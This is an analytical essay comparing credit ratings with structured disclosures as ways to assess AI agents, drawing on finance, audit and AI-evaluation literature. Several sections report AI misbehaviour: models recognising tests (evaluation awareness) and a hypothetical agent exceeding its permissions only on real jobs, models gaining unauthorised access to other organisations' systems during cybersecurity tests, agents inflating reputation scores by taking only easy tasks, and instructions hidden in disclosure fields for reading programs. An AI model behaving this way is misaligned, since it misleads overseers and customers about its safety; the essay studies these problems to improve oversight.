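In April 2009, G20 leaders agreed that rating agencies needed more effective oversight, although Coffee notes that even the agencies' harshest critics disagreed about what to do. In 2010, the United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. Banks, for example, now have to judge for themselves whether a borrower can meet its commitments. The Act also called for disclosure when issuers ask for ratings, which would let investors take ratings shopping into account. White's *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* reports that the government sued S&P for fraud in February 2013 over its mortgage ratings from 2004 to 2007.

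A more radical proposal was to have an independent body choose the rater for each structured security. The issuer would still have paid, but it could no longer have rewarded lenient raters with its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a study of the idea in December 2012 and has not adopted it.

Reliance on ratings has proved hard to undo. Private contracts, investment funds' policies and some regulations still refer to them. Smaller agencies have taken business from the big three in mortgage securities, but the evidence on catering gives little reason to expect that more competition alone will make ratings more accurate. How much the reforms helped is also hard to measure, because the market they were meant to fix had almost disappeared. Worldwide sales of CDOs fell from $552 billion in 2006 to $53 billion in 2008, two years before the Act.

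### Faults of the verdict and faults of the incentives

The failure of credit ratings only partly counts against summary ratings. A structured disclosure would have exposed some of the problems, but an issuer that can choose a lenient rater can also choose a lenient auditor for its disclosure.

| Cause | Main fault | Would separate facts have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| One scale for company bonds and CDOs | The single verdict | Yes, by showing that they fail in different conditions |
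| Underestimated correlation | The evidence | Yes, for experts able to try other estimates |
| Grades above the model's result | Judgement, probably under commercial pressure | Yes, if they included the model's result |
| Payment by the issuer | Incentives | Very little |
| Shopping | Incentives | Only with a list of every rater the issuer had asked |
| Rules requiring a high grade | How regulators used the verdict | Partly, since a rule can also name a specific fact |

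The clearest fault in the ratings themselves was that they used the same scale for company bonds and for slices of pooled debt. A company can go bankrupt through its own bad luck, even in good times. The top slice of a large, varied pool fails mainly when the whole economy does badly, which is also when an investor's other holdings lose value. Coval and colleagues argue that investors should therefore have demanded much higher returns on these slices than on company bonds with the same grade. Investors could not see this difference from the grade, which described only how likely a loss was and how large it might be.

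Griffin and colleagues recommend that agencies publish their assumptions, data, methods, fees and any changes they make to the model's result. This would keep the rating and add much of what a structured disclosure contains.

### Which causes apply to AI agents

**Shared models** are the closest parallel to the bonds' shared dependence on house prices. A firm might have a second agent check the bill agent's payments. If each agent misses 1% of forged invoices and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss one in 10,000. But if both run on the same model, the same forgery may fool them both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the two bonds gives about one in 200, or 50 times as many. A rater who tested the agents separately would not detect this correlation.

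An insurer has the same problem on a larger scale. If 1,000 insured firms each have a 1% chance of losing £50,000 in a year, the insurer should expect to pay an average of £500,000 a year. If the losses are unrelated, it will rarely pay more than about £1 million in a year. If a faulty model update causes all 1,000 firms to lose £50,000 together once every hundred years or so, the average is the same, but the insurer has to pay £50 million at once. A grade based on each agent's expected losses would be identical in both cases. A disclosure that named each agent's model and version would let the insurer count how many of its customers depend on the same one.

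A short track record is also a problem for AI agents, and in one way a worse one than it was for mortgages, because an update can make last year's results irrelevant. Credit ratings also drew finer distinctions than most agent tests could support. In Fitch's figures, the yearly default rate was 0.02% for AAA and 0.06% for the next grade down. If two agents made serious errors at those rates and a rater tested each on 10,000 tasks, the riskier agent would do at least as well as the safer one about one time in ten.

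But bad ratings of agents could come to light faster. Becker and Milbourn point out that defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, so a careless rating agency can keep its reputation for a long time. If an AI agent that handles bills pays the wrong suppliers, its faults will show within weeks, provided that customers report their losses publicly. Such reports would do less to expose a rater who overlooked a rare but catastrophic failure.

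It is easier to design software to earn a good grade than to design a factory to earn one. Developers can adjust an agent until it passes a known test, much as bankers adjusted CDOs to get high ratings. Raters can prevent this by keeping the test secret, as AILuminate does.

**Dependence on the developer** can exist even when the developer pays no fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that outside assessors usually need a special contract to see information that AI companies keep private. The public rarely sees the contract's terms, and the company can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A company could therefore drop an unwelcome assessment or refuse access next time, even if somebody else paid the assessor. The paper covers leading AI developers, but a company selling a business agent would have the same power over anyone who needed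 to see its logs.

**A grade as a condition of entry** would recreate the legal problem in the market for agents. Suppose a marketplace lists only agents with at least a B, and a listing is worth £50,000 to a developer. A rater who passed all 100 applicants without testing them could collect up to £5 million. A rater who spent £5,000 testing each one and passed only the 60 that deserved it would have to charge about £92,000 per pass to earn as much. Honest grading would be as profitable only if an accurate B were worth about £42,000 more to those developers than the listing alone, or if the marketplace was likely to catch and remove the lax rater.

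Brundage and colleagues want governments to require, when buying AI, that leading developers be audited and have insurance for AI risks. Requiring an audit gives developers less reason to look for a lenient auditor than requiring a particular grade, because an audit with a poor result still meets the requirement. A marketplace could also set a specific condition, such as a £500 limit on any payment made without approval. Developers might still lie about the limit, but a rater would have less room to be generous than with an overall score.

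### Who else could pay for the checking

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) is an early attempt to design a system that avoids these problems. Governments would decide what results AI companies must achieve and require them to buy oversight from competing private regulators. The companies would still pay the regulators, but the government would supervise both the regulators and their market. Clark and Hadfield use credit rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as examples of the limits of mixing public and private regulation. They find more encouraging examples in medical device certification and the regulation of legal services in the UK.

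Their design addresses a weakness of the old system: US regulators gave credit ratings legal force but did little to supervise their quality. It still depends on the government being able to tell a good private regulator from a lenient one. If the government can't, the requirement to buy oversight could recreate the demand for easy grades.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The history of credit ratings gives some idea of how the main payment models might work.

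Users could pay the raters, as investors once did. A bank might buy a report on an agent it plans to use in every branch, but few households would buy one on a bill-paying app. If the report were published, it would also help people who hadn't paid as much as those who had. Fazeli's results also suggest that paying customers don't always want accuracy. A manager who has already chosen an agent and needs a B rating to satisfy company policy may prefer a generous rater.

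Insurers have a better reason to want accurate ratings, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But they care mainly about the losses they cover. If a policy pays at most £10,000 per incident, the insurer has little reason to find out whether an agent could lose £1 million. Insurers may also avoid sharing what they learn with competitors.

Developers could instead pay into a common fund, with an independent body assigning the auditors, much as in the proposal the SEC studied. The companies that profit from agents would then fund the audits without choosing the auditors. But auditors sure of their next assignment might do careless work, so the body would have to measure their performance. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. For bill-paying agents,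 such a body could compare each auditor's verdicts with the wrong payments that customers later reported. It would have good reason to investigate if the agents one auditor had passed lost money twice as often as those another had passed, for similar customers and work.

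## Checking the information and keeping it current

Even an auditor with no conflict of interest will pass a dangerous agent if the records are false or out of date. Suppose the bill-paying agent sent ten payments to the wrong account in its test of 1,000 invoices, and the developer deleted seven of them from the log. Both a disclosure and a B grade based on that log would mislead customers. The same would happen if the log was accurate in May but the developer replaced the model in June. The choice between a disclosure and a grade can still affect how much a developer gains by cheating and how easily others can detect it.

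### Ratings built on self-reported figures

Two of a nursing home's five stars could depend on figures that the home reported itself. *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) examined whether Californian homes inflated these figures. Homes that gained stars also tended to make more profit, which gave them a reason to inflate, and improvements in the self-reported figures did not always reflect better care. The researchers had no independent record of what the homes should have reported, so they relied on a prediction model. It identified 6% to 8.5% of homes as likely inflators, but it can't prove that any particular home lied.

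In 2018, Medicare began to calculate nursing homes' staffing stars from payroll data instead of the homes' own summaries, which had covered only two weeks. Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News reported that staffing was lower under the new method at seven in ten of more than 14,000 homes, with an average decrease of 12%. The drop may not be entirely due to false reporting, because some homes may have accurately reported two unusually well-staffed weeks.

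US bond funds told Morningstar what share of their bonds fell into each credit grade, and Morningstar used these summaries to judge how risky each fund was. The funds also had to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission a list of every bond they held, which was available to investors. In *Don't Take Their Word for It*, Chen, Cohen and Gurun (2021) compared the summaries with the filings and found that up to 31.4% of funds had reported safer holdings than they really had.

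Funds benefited from the false summaries because risky bonds usually earn more interest. A fund that returns 5% looks excellent beside safe funds that return 4%, but ordinary beside risky funds that also return 5%. The misclassified funds received more Morningstar stars and attracted more money, although they were mediocre performers for the risk they took. Morningstar disputed the findings, partly because of how the researchers had treated bonds without a credit grade. But the misclassified funds also did badly when risky bonds crashed, as one would expect if they held more of those bonds.

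A disclosure that repeated the funds' summaries would have misled investors as the stars did. The detailed filings exposed the problem because they listed individual bonds, which anyone could look up, and because the funds had sent them to a regulator for another purpose. The equivalent for the bill agent might be the bank's record of payments that customers asked it to recall. If the developer reports three wrong payments per 1,000 and the bank receives 12 recall requests per 1,000, the developer needs to explain the difference. A grade of B provides no number to compare with the bank's record.

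Someone still has to compare the summary with the underlying information. The bond funds' filings were public all along, but few investors would check a list of several hundred bonds against a summary.

### Stopping at the line

A rating with a threshold can change behaviour without anyone lying. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) studied how manufacturers responded to the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. A refrigerator qualified if it used a set percentage less electricity than the federal limit. Manufacturers offered many models that only just met the requirement, and charged more for models with the label.

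These refrigerators did save electricity, so the threshold helped, but it rewarded improvement only up to that point. Suppose an agent must make no more than five wrong payments per 1,000 to earn a B. A developer whose agent makes six has a strong reason to eliminate one, while a developer whose agent makes 20 gains nothing by cutting that to 10. A developer whose agent makes three has no reason to improve it until an A is within reach.

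Bunching can also be a sign of cheating. If 40 agents score between 80 and 81 and only six score between 79 and 80, either developers are aiming for 80 or somebody is rounding scores up. A rater could investigate by retesting a few of the 40 with new invoices.

Publishing exact figures removes the rater's threshold, but customers and marketplaces set their own. If a marketplace admits only agents that limit each payment to £500, a developer could design an agent to pay an £800 bill in two instalments of £400. The disclosed limit would be accurate, but it would no longer protect anybody from an £800 mistake.

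### Boilerplate and selective reporting

Companies can meet disclosure requirements with text that contains little information. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, found that US companies' annual reports grew longer between 1996 and 2013, with more boilerplate and repetition and a smaller share of hard information. New disclosure requirements explained most of the extra length.

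Fixed fields with shared definitions make boilerplate harder to use, but they don't prevent a developer from choosing which results to enter. If the bill agent makes three errors per 1,000 payments on average, a test of 1,000 invoices has about a 5% chance of finding none. A developer who runs ten such tests has about a 40% chance of getting at least one with no errors. Publishing only that result would be misleading, even though the test was genuine.

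Selective reporting is well documented in medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where companies had to register their trials in advance. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and all but one of these appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive. Doctors who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged only 51% positive.

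The FDA could spot the missing trials because it knew about them before anyone had seen the results. A disclosure for AI agents could similarly require developers to list every test they started. But an outsider would struggle to tell whether the list was complete, because a company can test software on its own computers without telling anyone.

### What a reviewer with more access can find

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes its own assessment of how likely those models are to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report includes some embarrassing facts, such as a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm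 from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, as low.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, read the internal version and published its review in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring of its models look weaker than the public evidence suggested, and even an expert reader could not have learned this from the public version.

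Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. A right of veto matters even when a company doesn't use it, because the public might never hear of a review that a company blocked.

A public statement can also be accurate but omit what readers most need. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described AI as speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording works like a wide grade because it covers both 1.2 and 1.97. METR's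 reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

#### Mistakes that the company had missed

Outside review can also reveal errors that a company made in good faith. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

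A structured disclosure in July would have listed three incidents, and a rater would have counted three. An honest developer with incomplete records can therefore mislead readers as badly as a dishonest one. The usual protections against fraud, such as fines for false statements, do little about such mistakes.

Review can also change what a company tells the public. In May, METR (2026) found that the previous edition of Anthropic's Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

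#### The price of more access

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as an employee. But reviewers who see more confidential material may be able to publish a smaller share of what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other developers speed up.

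The chair of a committee of British MPs then wrote to ask about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing material and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Much like someone reading a grade, the public then has a conclusion from people who have seen the evidence but little means of checking it.

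In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. If they publish only a judgement, nobody can tell a careful evaluator from one the company chose for being friendly. Cotra, whose work includes METR investigations, accepts that full openness is impossible.

The argument is strongest where a conclusion depends on difficult judgements, as with the risk that AI systems escape human control. An auditor who counts the bill agent's wrong payments needs less judgement, so customers lose less if the invoices stay private. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, partly addresses the harder cases by stating that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. A structured disclosure could have a field for the same statement,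 signed by the reviewer.

### How much an audit can rule out

"Independently audited" can describe three weeks of testing from outside a company or several years of auditing from inside it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know which kind of audit a conclusion is based on.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
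| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Tests from outside and some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documentation | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the systems' internals, samples of logs, and staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
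| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and major training runs that the company didn't disclose | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

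The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without checking. At AAL-1, an auditor would probably accept the bill agent's doctored log. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests. With 500 invoices, they would find about five wrong payments on average, compared with one or two if the log were accurate, so they would have a good chance of noticing the discrepancy.

As with the Agent Reliability Profile's levels, a high AAL doesn't mean an agent is safe. But the AALs apply to developers of the most advanced AI and their practices, while the Profile's levels apply to one deployment. A bank could use a model from a developer that had passed an AAL-2 audit, even if no one outside the bank had checked how its staff approve payments.

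Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought the two higher levels might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. METR's October review falls short of AAL-1 in one respect, because the reviewers read a confidential report but did not test the models. METR's November assessment seems closer to AAL-2.

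They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. A developer with 100,000 customers could recover the cost of the cheapest audit by charging each customer $3. A developer with 200 customers would have to charge each $1,500, so small developers will need something much cheaper or a shared audit of the platform they build on.

### Agents that recognise a test

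An auditor with complete and honest records can still get the wrong answer if the agent behaves differently during tests. Some AI models can recognise when someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

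Suppose the bill agent recognises 90% of test jobs as tests and never exceeds its permissions on those, but exceeds them on 1% of the jobs it takes to be real. A test of 1,000 jobs would show about one violation, whereas 1,000 real jobs would produce about ten. A disclosure would report the one violation from the test, and a summary rating based on it might be an A.

Neither form solves this problem, but a disclosure can show how realistic the test was and put the result next to figures from real use. A large difference between the two would be a reason for suspicion. A rater could make the same comparison and lower the grade, but customers would have to trust the rater's decision about how much. Data from real use have a serious drawback for rare and severe failures, because somebody has to suffer the failure before it appears in the data.

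### When a true result goes out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. A new tool or permission can also make the conclusions misleading. The researchers want conclusions to lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer holds. They would combine occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as how a company is run, with extra reviews after major releases or incidents and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

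Suppose a tester finds on 1 June that the bill agent sends three payments in 1,000 to the wrong account. On 16 June the developer switches to a new model, and the rate rises to 12 in 1,000 without anybody noticing. A firm that makes 1,000 payments a month with the agent would then have nine extra wrong payments a month. How long this goes on depends on the rule for expiry:

- **A fixed-date certificate** stays valid for a year from the test, whatever happens to the agent.
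- **A rating under surveillance** stays in force while the rater keeps watching. On the first of each month, the rater checks 200 recent payments and suspends the B grade if at least three went to the wrong account.
- **A disclosure voided by named changes** lists events that end its validity, including a new model.

| Expiry rule | What customers see after 16 June | Extra wrong payments before the warning |
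|---|---|---|
| Fixed-date certificate | "Valid" until 31 May | About 100 |
| Rating under surveillance | B until a monthly check finds the problem | About 16 on average |
| Disclosure voided by named changes | "Void" from 16 June, if somebody records the update | None |

**Surveillance** is slow in this example because 200 payments are a small sample. Each check has a 43% chance of finding three or more errors at the new rate. If the rater suspended the grade after a single error, the check would catch the change about nine times in ten, but it would also suspend the old, unchanged agent almost every second month. Surveillance can also fail for less technical reasons. The credit rating agencies were watching the energy company Enron in 2001 and still rated it investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy.

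**Voiding** gives the earliest warning but leaves customers with no current result. If a new test takes two weeks, the firm has to pay about 500 bills by hand or use an agent that nobody has checked. This would happen even after an update that made the agent safer. A developer who updated the model every two weeks might never have a valid disclosure. Hsu and colleagues therefore want the Profile to distinguish changes that void it from those that need only a partial retest and those that do not affect its claims.

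A list of named changes also covers only what its writers thought of. If criminals invent a new kind of forged invoice, the agent becomes more dangerous even though it has not changed, and the disclosure stays valid. A rater who keeps counting wrong payments could notice the increase. The two rules therefore work better together, because surveillance can catch unexpected effects whose causes are not on the list.

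Any of these rules could apply to either form. A certificate could list the changes that void it, and many disclosures have only a date. A structured disclosure has the advantage of naming the model version tested, so a customer who knows which version is running can tell when the result no longer applies, even if the issuer has failed to withdraw it. A rating would give customers the same protection if the version were printed next to the grade.

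Customers also have to recheck the disclosure. A firm that saved a copy on 1 June would still see three errors in 1,000 and a valid signature unless a person or program checked the disclosure's status before the next payment.

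## When software reads the disclosure

A program can read every field of a disclosure in less than a second, and it can check the disclosure before every payment, which no bookkeeper would do. This could remove the main practical reason for ratings, that people don't read the details. If each buyer had a program that read every agent's disclosure and applied the buyer's own limits and losses, each would get a verdict as quick to use as a grade but fitted to that buyer's risks.

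For this to work, the disclosure has to be machine-readable, meaning that software can find each fact without guessing. The software has to apply the facts correctly and serve its user rather than its supplier. The developer who writes the disclosure must not be able to manipulate the software.

### One buyer's rule

A small firm might use a bill-paying agent only if the agent needs approval for payments above $100, has been independently tested, and has not changed since its last test. The table applies this rule to the disclosures of two invented agents.

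| Condition | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Highest payment without approval is $100 or less | $80: met | $500: not met |
| An independent assessor tested the agent | Level 3: met | Level 3: met |
| The version running is the version tested | 4.1 and 4.1: met | 4.2 and 4.1: not met |
| No condition on wrong payments | 6 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 |
| **Verdict** | **Accept** | **Reject** |

Q made fewer mistakes in its test, so a rater who cared mostly about accuracy would probably have ranked it first. The program can list its reasons for rejecting Q, so the firm can ask Q's developer for a lower cap and a new test. A larger firm that approves every payment itself could drop the first condition and would then reject Q only until somebody tested version 4.2.

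The firm also has to decide what the program does with an empty field. If the program skips blanks, a developer can get an agent to pass by leaving out the assurance level. The firm can prevent this by treating a blank as a failure. If several agents pass, the program can rank them by the firm's expected loss from each.

### Finding a fact and using it

Company filings show that regulators can make disclosures machine-readable. A 2018 US rule required tags inside the ordinary text of filings, with deadlines phased in until 2021, according to *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025). A tag marks a figure as revenue, for example, so software doesn't have to infer this from the surrounding sentence. Developers of AI agents aren't required to use an equivalent. Most of what they publish about agents is prose, and a program can't apply the $100 limit to a document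 that doesn't mention the cap.

Where the prose does contain the facts, a language model might extract them. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), which seemed to offer strong support for this idea, was withdrawn in October 2025 after a co-author could not replicate key results, so it is no longer evidence for it. The paper had reported that the tone of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries of a large sample of company reports and conference calls explained share price movements better than the tone of the originals. Even if the results had held up, they concerned general tone, and the buyer in the example needs exact figures.

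In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) tested whether a model that can find a fact also uses it. They took condensed annual reports from 12 US companies and inserted a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They then added more and more unrelated text. In one session they asked the model whether to buy or sell, and in another what the report said about the risk.

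In a document of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the risk paragraph made the main model tested, a small version of Qwen3.5, 3.2 percentage points more likely to favour selling. At 128,000 tokens, the paragraph had no more effect than an irrelevant one, although the model could still describe the risk correctly for all 12 companies. More capable models retained some of the effect. The largest open-weight model tested still showed an effect of 3.4 points at full length, while in the commercial model qwen3.8-max, the effect on estimated default risk fell by about half.

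Letting the main model reason for longer did not solve the problem, and having it first summarise the document in chunks made it worse, because the summaries left out the risk. Placing a short, structured statement of the relevant facts just before the decision did work, raising the effect at full length to 8.5 points. The paper is a preliminary draft about investment, but it suggests that a form with fixed fields would suit a model better than a hundred-page system card.

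It also suggests a test for a reading program. The firm should raise P's payment cap from $80 to $500 in a copy of the disclosure and check that the verdict changes. Asking the program for the cap isn't enough, because it could answer correctly and still ignore the cap in its verdict.

Once the facts are in fields, ordinary code can apply the rule without judgement from a language model. Language models are also good at following simple, explicit limits. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping agents on instructions to stay within a budget or pick a certain colour or brand, and the newest models in the study almost never failed.

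### Shortcuts in AI shopping

The same models were less dependable when their instructions left the choice open. Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop with eight products in two rows of four, and asked each agent to buy whatever would suit a typical person. They randomly varied the products' positions, badges, prices and ratings. The table shows the estimated effect of these changes on a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

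| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The models' choices depended partly on a product's position, which was random and so, unlike a better rating, could not be a sensible reason to choose it. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, and Gemini leaned towards the right.

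Position and the badge still swayed all three models when a plain list of data fields replaced the web page, and telling the models to ignore position made little difference. An AI reader with all the details may therefore rely on somebody else's summary rating while its user assumes that it assessed the details itself.

#### Newer models and newer tests

Later models made fewer simple mistakes in the same study. When one product cost 1% less than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper one more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%, whereas GPT-4.1 missed slightly cheaper products about 9% of the time. But an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so sellers could gain or lose customers without changing anything.

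Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such influences in money. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If that happened at $110 when the other product cost $100, the sentence was worth 10%. With each of six kinds of wording, the product was chosen at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the wordings were worth from 1.6% to 21.4%. The effects also differed between models. Most of the sentences had little effect on Jev, a model that gives a probability for each choice instead of writing text, but the strongest claims about popularity did change its choices.

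That study appeared in October 2026, but its main model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so it doesn't show whether the best current models have the same weaknesses. An audit of popular chatbots gives some reason to doubt at least their consistency. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,536 answers to shopping questions and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request.

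The firm's rule offers some protection against shortcuts, because P meets all three conditions wherever it appears in a list. Shortcuts become a problem if a language model then chooses freely among the agents that pass.

### Writing for machine readers

Software has been reading companies' disclosures for years, and companies have learned to write for it. Automated downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to the summary of *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and avoided words that algorithms would count as negative.

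Two events helped the researchers link the change in wording to the machines. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a way to score the tone of financial documents by counting positive and negative words, and in 2018 the language model BERT became available. Cao and colleagues found that companies adjusted their tone more if they needed outside finance, and so had more to gain, or if they faced less risk of being sued. The researchers warn that manipulation and collusion could result.

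A company can change the tone of a disclosure or a product description without stating anything false. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI shoppers, without inventing features. On average, the products gained 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points of market share, depending on which AI model was shopping. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

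Fixed fields leave less room for this, because wording can't change a $500 cap into an $80 one. Fields that contain prose, such as the description of an agent's operating domain, still leave room for it. A developer could also hide instructions to the reading program there, as an attacker might in an invoice. The firm can reduce the risk by basing its rule only on numbers, dates and entries from a fixed list.

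Developers could also respond by publishing less. In *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, Bertomeu models AI readers that sometimes invent information. Investors then find it harder to tell when a company has stayed silent, and they give less credit to a genuine but middling result. Both effects make silence more attractive, and companies' behaviour after ChatGPT's launch was consistent with the theory. A program that copies values directly from fields and treats every blank field as a failure would remove much of this incentive.

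### Who supplies the reading program

A marketplace that earns commission on every agent it sells might offer buyers a free program for choosing one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that major companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations.

A sponsor can use a chatbot to steer people's choices. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants, in which many more people selected randomly chosen e-books when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they had ordinary placement in search results. But when participants could swap their book for a dollar, the researchers found no significant sign that people the chatbot had persuaded valued their books less, so the experiments don't show that the steering left people worse off.

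People can judge whether they like a book, but the owner of the small firm may not find out for months that the program recommended an inferior bill agent. An explicit rule makes favouritism easier to detect, because the owner can run it on the same disclosures in a rival's program and should get the same answer. Given an instruction like "find me a trustworthy agent", two honest programs could choose different agents, so a difference would not prove favouritism.

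### Agents that choose other agents

When one agent hires another, a program makes the choice, and it may have only a reputation score to go on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that an agent can inflate such a score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

Suppose agent M completes 99% of 500 simple look-ups and 80% of 500 contract reviews, while agent N completes 98% of 1,000 look-ups. M is slightly better at look-ups, and N has never reviewed a contract, but N looks far better by overall success rate, with 98% to M's 89.5%.

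Tomašev and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular kind of work. An agent that needed a legal document translated could search for others with a credential for that work, issued by a body it had reason to trust. They also distinguish reputation, an agent's public record, from trust, the private threshold each client sets for a given task. A disclosure differs from a personal verdict in much the same way. Trust could also determine permissions, so that an agent with a limited record could work only under a low payment cap and closer supervision.

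The proposal makes cherry-picking harder, but an agent can still accept only the shortest contracts. Dividing the record also leaves less evidence in each category. If 1,000 jobs fall into 50 categories, each has an average of 20, too few for a perfect record to rule out a high failure rate. Someone also has to stop agents from issuing flattering credentials to one another. Tomašev and colleagues describe the design but have not tested it in a working market.

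Longer chains are harder to check. If A hires B and B passes part of the work to C, A may have no contract with C and no right to see its logs. In the proposed system, B would monitor C and send A a signed report, so A would depend on B's competence as an inspector as well as on B's own work. Reid and colleagues point out that on the open internet no central authority governs all the agents involved, so there may be nobody to make C disclose anything.

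### Default settings, blame and shared mistakes

A personal verdict is still a summary rating, because one answer stands for many facts. But unlike with an ordinary rating, the buyer chooses the rule and can look up the facts behind the verdict. If the program comes with a default limit of $500 and hardly anyone changes it, the supplier has in effect set the limit for nearly everyone and become a rater, perhaps without the scrutiny a rater would attract.

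Responsibility for mistakes is also harder to assign than with a grade. Suppose the firm accepts an agent that then sends $400 to the wrong account without approval. If the disclosure gave a cap of $80, its issuer is obviously to blame. If it gave $500 and the program passed the agent anyway, the program's supplier is at fault. If the firm never set a limit, the firm is at fault. Tomašev and colleagues warn that responsibility can become so spread out that nobody can tell who is to blame. To work that out, the firm would need a saved copy of the disclosure, the rule and the verdict from the day it chose the agent. Even then, the supplier's contract might exclude liability.

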